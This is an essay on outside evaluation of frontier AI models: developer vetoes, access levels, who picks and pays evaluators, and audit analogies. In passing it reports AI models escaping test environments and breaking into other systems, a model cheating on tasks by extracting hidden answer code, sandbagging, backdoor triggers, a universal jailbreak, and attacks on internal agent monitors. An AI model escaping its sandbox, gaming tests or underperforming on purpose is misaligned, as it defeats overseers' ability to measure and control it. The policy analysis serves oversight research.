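# Should AI Developers Be Able to Veto the Tools Used to Evaluate Their Models?

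## What outside evaluation involves and where a developer can refuse

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make these models by training a very large program on text and other data until it can answer questions, write software and, as an "agent", work through long tasks on a computer without help. Engineers don't specify in advance everything a model will be able to do, so its developer and anyone else who wants to know must test it.

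An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or talk a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Others measure propensity, which is what the model tends to do with its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a propensity test checks whether the model did the right thing with a given input, and how severe the harm would be if it did not. Testers also attack a model's safeguards to learn whether a determined user could get around them. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to ship with it.

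Developers run most of these tests themselves but also have reasons to bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a guard against self-confirmation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives accountability as the reason. The company cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Governments want to know whether an upcoming model would help someone build a weapon. Researchers and nonprofits worry that without outside evaluation, the public has to take the companies' word. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points to a run of incidents in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies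 for reporting it, but nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened.

External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety evidence, and there are not many of them. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio tests for biological risk with tools such as its Virology Capabilities Test. The British government has the UK AI Security Institute, and the US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Department of Commerce. Large commercial firms are now entering the field as well. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five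 years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

### One evaluation from beginning to end

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). METR tested the model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The developer can refuse at five points in such a project.

The first thing a developer can refuse is the **evaluator**. An unreleased model is on computers the developer controls, so outsiders can access it only if invited. OpenAI gave METR access under a standard non-disclosure agreement. A developer can turn down an evaluator without giving a reason or replying to the request.

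Outside evaluation also involves **access**, which is how deeply the evaluator can examine the model. An evaluator with black-box access sends queries and reads the answers, while one with white-box access can inspect the model's internal workings. METR's access to Sol was closer to black-box. It queried the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and could read the raw chain of thought, the working notes that the model produces before it answers. OpenAI also supplied what it called a "railfree" version and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was more than OpenAI's default, which is to give assessors the version of a model meant for the public, though it provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. One form of deeper access is the helpful-only model, which the developer trains to answer any request so that testers can measure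 capability without refusals getting in the way.

The third point is the choice of **tools**. An evaluation tool is anything the evaluator uses to produce a result, such as a set of test questions, an AI agent that probes for weaknesses, or an automated grader, which is an AI model that scores another model's answers. The harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory during a test, is also an evaluation tool. A poorly designed harness can make a strong model look weak. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation". OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness, and METR ran its own suite of software tasks.

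METR used those tasks to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on its own harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheats as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. Whoever controlled the scoring rule could therefore have changed the headline figure more than twentyfold.

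A developer can also decline one kind of test and offer another. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI ran the worst-case misuse experiments itself and invited outsiders to review its methods. It said that few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure to run such experiments. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

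The fourth point is the handling of **data**, which carries risks for both sides. The evaluator's test questions pass through the developer's servers, and a question that ends up in training data no longer measures much. To guard against this, the developer can agree to zero data retention, meaning it does not store the evaluator's prompts or the model's outputs. OpenAI offers this "where needed". The developer also shares secrets with the evaluator and wants to know who will see them. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. A developer that finds such precautions too weak can refuse to proceed.

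The last step is **publication**. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on Sol before it appeared. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review was about confidentiality, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had worked under the same approval requirement on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025.

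METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk framework. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI went further in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, claiming that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's published summary supports only the claim about the "Critical" threshold.

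### Four ways to refuse

A **contractual veto** is a written right to stop something. Anthropic held one over a METR review of its August 2026 risk report, which allowed it to block publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did neither and that its feedback led only to minor changes. However, the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing.

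**Refusing to cooperate** requires no contract. The developer can withhold the model or leave the evaluation. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could leave without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report covers four companies, but readers would have had no way to know if a fifth had started and then quit.

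A developer sets a **condition** when it agrees to a request but attaches restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Whether such a condition is reasonable depends on whether the evaluator can still do the job. Working on the company's premises may be inconvenient, but it also brings the evaluator closer to the evidence, whereas a ban on outside software could make a test impossible.

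With a **reasoned objection**, the developer argues that a test is flawed or a sentence in the report is wrong, and somebody else decides. METR's pilot also allowed this. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report as notice, and it made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments. The same project let a company drop out without explanation but gave it no power to approve the final text.

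### Before release and after it

The developer's power comes from being the only party with access to the model, which ends when the model is released. Once the developer offers the model through a public interface, anyone with an account can test it. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an evaluator can download them and test the model without dealing with the developer.

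METR's record fits this pattern. METR labels each report on its public list of evaluation reports either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve of the fifteen are partnerships. The other three, all from the first half of 2025, cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and have public weights. METR still does a good deal of work on released models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on evaluations of public models to judge how far AI could speed up AI research.

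Testing after release is a poor substitute in some respects. It comes too late to influence the decision to release. The public version also has its safeguards on, and testers with ordinary accounts don't get a helpful-only model or answers from the developer's staff. Some models are used inside the company for months before release. Others are never released, so the developer's veto over testing them never weakens. METR's *Updates* include a January 2025 argument that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before anyone deploys them publicly.

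In 2024 critics complained that developers gave outsiders barely any access to their models. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023 and, as far as outsiders could tell, had received no special access since. The complaint was slightly overstated, since Google had given outside groups some weeks of black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro early in 2024. But METR's list shows the same gap, with no entries between March 2023 and August 2024.

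That complaint is now out of date. METR has published eleven partnership evaluations since August 2024. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The dispute is now about the terms of evaluation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, should see or how they should report it.

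### The case for a veto and the case against

Developers have good reason to protect some information. Anthropic says that some information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator that holds such material becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and systematically probed its public-facing systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses. Developers also have reason to worry about test quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns that evaluators' methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. The Sol evaluation shows that even a careful evaluator can end up with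 a number it does not trust. A developer that can see why a test is broken ought to be able to say so before the result is publicized. METR accepts part of this case and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property.

The argument against a veto is that a developer with this much influence over a test can shape the verdict without falsifying anything. It can choose a friendlier evaluator, allow only a shallow test, or withhold the evidence readers need to judge the result. This matters because competent outsiders do disagree with developers. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models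 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both criticisms were made public, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

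Another, slower danger is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the party it evaluates. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be agreeable. METR acknowledged feeling this pressure in its four-company pilot. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

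## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that wants outsiders to test an unreleased model chooses them and usually offers to pay them. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked for the parties they judge for decades, so economists have been able to measure how this affects their judgments. AI evaluation differs in that some of its best-known evaluators refuse the developer's money, though they still need the developer to give them access to the model.

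### Current arrangements

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation as direct payment, credits for running its models, or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still worry that unfavorable results will hurt its chances of another contract. Outsiders can't easily judge how much money is at stake because assessors must keep the terms of their agreements confidential, according to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025.

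Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also pays its outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the outside testing of eight companies' models in late 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind had picked civil society groups and commercial firms for their expertise and paid them for their time, without naming them. These groups chose their own methods, but DeepMind's staff took the raw data, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. Because the evaluators are unnamed, readers cannot look up their records or find out whether they do other business with Google. Google has since worked with a named evaluator, METR, in the 2026 pilot. Elon Musk's company xAI also commissioned tests from evaluators it did not name, and the Chinese developer Z.ai used an academy that answers to a government ministry. The comparison lists no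 outside evaluators for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

Anthropic said in October 2026 that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It is unclear whether its deal with Accenture meets the second condition. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to test its models, although the same announcement said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic, as the largest corporate user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive losing the evaluation work, but it might be more reluctant to risk its wider relationship with Anthropic.

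Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI developers. METR does not accept payment from them. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations, pooled funds and individuals, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It declines donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models.

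Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite position. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should follow the model of established industries, in which clients pay for the work, and it generally asks for a fair market fee. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and it removes any employee with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. The policy makes sense if the aim is a field large enough to test every important model, since donors may not pay for that forever. It also means that Apollo's income depends on developers continuing to hire it.

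In November 2026 OpenAI brought in evaluators with different policies. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outsiders to work within the company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace for six weeks. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

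Those are sensible grounds for rejecting an individual. A company should not have to give a rival's part-time consultant access to its unreleased models. But an outsider can't tell whether a company rejected a researcher on those grounds or because the researcher is known for harsh reports. Transluce can at least take disagreements about the conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

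Goodfire, a small company that studies the internal workings of models, differs from the other three evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because the main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a press report that OpenAI, which Goodfire is now assessing, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, another leading developer, invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

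### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in his company and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do that job.

Part of the argument rests on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges applies the standard for accountants, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. The same history between managers at the accounting firm and the audited company would also matter. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have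 to recuse itself from work on Anthropic.

AI companies mainly sell tokens, so an evaluator that declines cash but accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens still receives something valuable. METR's origins also connect it to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its primary backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but concedes there is no proof.

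Gyges also objects to METR's size and lack of power. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also dismiss METR whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

The RAND story is a guess and deserves little weight. The point about tokens is stronger, though an evaluator has to run the model somehow, and free access for running tests is a smaller benefit than unrestricted money. Revocable access is the most serious of these objections because it would apply even to an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic. Gyges identifies no finding that METR softened, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments in both May and November 2026. But conflict-of-interest rules for accountants apply without proof of bias, and they should, because outsiders can't see what an auditor chose to leave out.

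METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, publishes a shared standard for such disclosures across the field, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the 19-page standard for gaps. Its question about employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while they are evaluating the developer. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals' rules cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

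Bak-Coleman gives two real cases in which the checklist did not show an evaluator's ties to a developer. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's report on its four-company pilot, which covered OpenAI, but the checklist did not show his recent employment there. The first case is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section. The standard did not require METR to disclose the talks, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have filled in the checklist the same way and not mentioned them.

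AEF-1 also leaves a gap for competitors. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shareholding. Goodfire is the obvious test case, although the public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is weakest on future access. An evaluator that fears it won't be invited back after a harsh report has a conflict of interest that no questionnaire about shares and salaries will reveal.

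*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), an earlier post, traces the personal links between the forum's members. A METR board member previously advised Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds now support METR. Careers like these are normal in a small field, but they mean that the twelve organisations offer less variety than twelve unconnected ones would.

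Politicians and officials have criticized the evaluators on other grounds. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put a great deal of money into preventing AI catastrophes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended and repeated that it takes no money from the frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been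 small and that former lab employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

The two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator with friends and future employers at Anthropic might go easy on the company, while one with a background in a movement that fears AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger. Critics who combine the two complaints end up suspecting everyone qualified, which doesn't help anyone choose an evaluator. That general suspicion also suits a developer that would rather not be tested, since it can always find a reason to object to the next candidate. The alternatives in Curi's report are not obviously better. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the veteran programmer John Carmack.

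### How much a developer gains by choosing

A developer can influence the result through its choice of evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest and nobody feels any pressure. Suppose several competent evaluators could assess the same model, and their estimates of its risk would vary but be right on average. If the developer picks an evaluator at random, the expected error is zero. If it knows which evaluator would give the lowest estimate and hires that one, the published figure will on average be too low.

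On average, the lower of two independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s* lies *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*, below the mean. With three draws the gap is 3*s*/(2√π), or 0.85*s*, and with five it is 1.16*s*. The last column below gives the chance that the chosen evaluator will put the model's risk below the level at which the developer ought to hold the model back, assuming the true risk is one standard deviation above that level.

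| Evaluators to choose from | Average understatement of risk | Chance of clearing a model that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 58% |

Most of the increase in the chance of a wrong pass comes from the first few evaluators available to choose from. Having two nearly doubles the chance, and having five makes a wrong pass more likely than not.

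The calculation assumes that the developer can predict perfectly who will be lenient, and real developers can't. If the developer's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual estimates, the shift is half as large, so choosing the evaluator with the most favorable forecast out of three gains it 0.42*s*. If it can't predict the estimates at all, it gains nothing. But evaluators publish their methods and past reports, which help a developer predict their leniency, and a company that has worked with an evaluator for two years will know how its staff treat borderline cases. A developer can also avoid the need to predict by commissioning three assessments and letting the public see only one.

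The figures also assume that the evaluators err independently. People who trained together and use similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain from picking the best of three falls from 0.85*s* to about 0.60*s*. A developer therefore gains less from shopping around in the close-knit field that Bak-Coleman complains of, but the field's shared mistakes will appear in the report whoever the developer hires.

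Nobody seems to have published a measurement of *s* for frontier risk assessments, but there is reason to think it is large. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, even though they came from one evaluator and one set of tasks. If different evaluators' estimates typically varied by a factor of two, choosing the lowest of three would understate a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.8.

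However, the number of evaluators is often small. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed nine outside bodies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison (one of them a team at Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder), but they worked on different risks. SecureBio and the American and British government institutes all looked at biological capabilities, while only METR looked at the automation of AI research. Where just one organisation can do the work, the developer cannot choose between evaluators, and the calculation gives a bias of zero.

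That result is not very reassuring, because the calculation treats each evaluator's leniency as fixed. In practice, an evaluator can become more lenient if it sees lenient competitors winning the work or fears losing its access. The whole bell curve then shifts, and no formula limits how far.

### Pollution, bonds and company accounts

The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose its own auditor from a list of approved firms and paid the fee, and the auditor sent its pollution readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. They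 assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams remeasured pollution at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in chimney smoke, while independent measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the standard. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.2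 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters cut the most.

Randomised experiments on questions like this are rare, and the effect in this one was very large. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and added the accuracy bonus later, so its results don't show which of the changes caused the effect. A reform that copied the central pool but left out the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

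Bond ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The American agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but its ratings rose and the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers.

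The rise was concentrated among bonds that would bring S&P higher fees and among issuers with weaker credit, who had the most to gain from a better grade. This pattern is harder to explain by a general change in S&P's methods. This was not an experiment, and something else about those bonds could have changed in 1974. Still, a large and respected agency appears to have shifted its judgments when its source of income changed, even though no one had to bribe it.

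American lawmakers dealt with a similar problem in company audits after the energy firm Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but stopped executives from hiring the auditors who check their work. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee it, and committee members may not accept consulting fees from the company. The Act also bars audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

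A separate section of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids directors and officers to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rule in 2003, its examples of possible violations included offering an auditor a future job, threatening to cancel the engagement because the auditor objects to the company's accounting, and trying to have an uncooperative partner taken off the audit. Each closely resembles a worry about AI evaluators. Sarbanes-Oxley shows what lawmakers thought necessary, but it is weaker evidence of what works. It changed so much at once, including setting up a new body to inspect auditors, that any later improvement is hard to attribute to the hiring rule.

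### Why a developer might still be the best judge

One good argument for letting developers choose their own evaluators is that different evaluations require different expertise. Someone who can judge whether a model helps with virology may not be able to judge whether it helps with computer intrusion. The developer has usually run early versions of the tests and knows which skills they require. An official who assigned evaluators in rotation would know less about the model and might also know less about the evaluators.

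In capability testing, an evaluator poorly matched to the job tends to underestimate capabilities, because a bad harness or half-hearted elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. An evaluator captured by the developer is likely to make the same error. A public that wants dangerous models caught therefore has as much reason as the developer to care about competence.

Defenders of client choice also argue that auditors must protect their reputations, because clients won't pay for approval that nobody believes. Arthur Andersen lost its clients this way in 2002. The bond study gives this argument some support, since S&P left its ratings of most low-conflict bonds unchanged after the switch. But reputation failed to restrain S&P on high-conflict bonds, where restraint was most needed. In Gujarat, concern for reputation may even have discouraged accuracy, because the plants bought the audits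 and didn't want an auditor known for being accurate.

How well reputation keeps AI evaluators honest depends on who their audience is. METR's donors are paying for findings that governments and the public will believe, so a soft report could do it serious harm. A consulting firm that expects more business from the developer also has reason to protect a reputation for being easy to work with. Because DeepMind's evaluators for Gemini 2.5 Pro were unnamed, their work could not affect their public standing. A developer that relies on the reputation argument should publish its evaluators' names.

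Assigned evaluators might also become lazy. If firms are assigned work at random for a fixed fee, a careful firm earns no more than a careless one. The researchers in Gujarat guarded against this with repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy. Both depended on someone being able to return to the plant and find the right answer.

### What carries over to AI

That dependence is the main obstacle to copying Gujarat. A second team with good instruments can measure the dust coming out of a chimney and settle who was right, but there is no comparable way to measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Another team can check parts of an AI evaluation by rerunning a set of software tasks or regrading a sample of the transcripts. The overall judgment about risk, which matters most to a decision on release, is much harder to mark as right or wrong. An accuracy bonus for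 AI evaluators would therefore mostly reward the work that is easiest to check.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms to make a difference, as Gujarat had with its auditors. If only two or three organisations can test for a given risk, a lottery would mostly assign the same people to the same companies, and many of them already know each other. It would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, which the calculation above suggests is worthwhile, but it would do little about friendships, shared assumptions or job offers.

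Leniency is harder to detect in AI evaluation because the standards are young. Jiang and colleagues could spot the change at S&P because two agencies were grading the same bonds on comparable scales. AI evaluators have no common scale for overall risk, and two of them seldom publish verdicts on the same question about the same model. If an evaluator grew gradually more lenient over five years, a reader might have nothing to compare its verdicts with. Hiring two evaluators for one question and publishing both answers would help, even if the developer paid for both.

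The finding about payment probably carries over best, because it concerns how people respond to income, which isn't peculiar to bonds. It applies most directly to Accenture and to evaluators that charge fees, such as Apollo, even if neither is dishonest. METR and Transluce don't charge a fee, which ought to count in their favour, but they still depend on the developer for access. Without access, an evaluator cannot report on an unreleased model, and a central fund cannot secure it if the developer refuses. A pooled fund of the kind Anthropic says it would prefer might replace METR's free tokens, but Anthropic could still decline to invite METR back.

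Sarbanes-Oxley takes the hiring decision away from the people being examined, an approach that doesn't require a large field of evaluators or a mature science. OpenAI already has a board committee that hears Transluce's complaints and will receive its complete findings. At a listed company, the audit committee also appoints the auditor and sets the fee. Such a committee may not be fully independent of the executives, and its members may share the executives' interest in a smooth release. But an evaluator who answers to the committee has less reason to worry about annoying a team whose model is behind schedule.

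## How much access the evaluator gets

A company could let its board hire a fully independent evaluator and then give that evaluator only a chat window. The report would be honest, but it would omit anything the evaluator couldn't learn through chat. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts that a developer can grant or withhold separately: access to the model, information about it, and time.

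### What each kind of access makes possible

The shallowest access is the interface that customers use, with every safeguard switched on. Evaluators need it to test whether the safeguards work. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released safeguards were better than the ones that failed.

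Many of those safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. An evaluator who can't turn the filters off can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or the filters are blocking its dangerous answers. The difference matters because users sometimes get past filters, and someone who stole the model wouldn't run them.

With the filters off, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters disabled. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model refused nothing and outscored every human expert who had taken it. On longer tasks, it refused more often. It wholly or partly refused in 23% of attempts at one task about evading the screening of DNA orders, and it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that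 SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Sometimes it declined and then supplied part of the answer. A helpful-only model would have removed most of this confusion. Without one, an evaluator can't properly measure how much the model could help someone who got around its refusals.

The raw chain of thought can show why a model failed. If a model fails a hacking test, its chain of thought may show whether it didn't know how to proceed or decided not to try. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and it can look the same as incompetence when they see only the answers. The chain of thought can also show a model planning to cheat. METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

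Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. It shows what a model could do if a determined user retrained it, which is possible for any model with public weights or a customer fine-tuning service. It can also bring back behavior that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

Log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, help evaluators measure rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who only samples conversations needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, the same behavior would occur about 100 times a day. If the dangerous output is a particular phrase, log-probabilities let the evaluator calculate how likely it is in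 a given conversation without waiting for it to appear. They help much less with a long course of action that the model could carry out in many ways.

Activations are the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it computes an answer. Gradients measure how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare testing a model without access to its activations and gradients to doing biology without a microscope. One of their examples is the backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by asking questions, but gradients can help with the search. Activations may also show that a model has recognized a test, even if its output never mentions this.

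Some risks depend on what happens inside the company. For example, evaluators can't tell whether AI is speeding up its developer's research just by querying a model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed this partly from internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. METR noted that the report only summarized the results. Anthropic did, though, give METR (2026) the unredacted text of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Access to working systems goes further, letting evaluators find vulnerabilities that they could not find by querying a model. According to METR, outsiders who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

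### Ten days with o1

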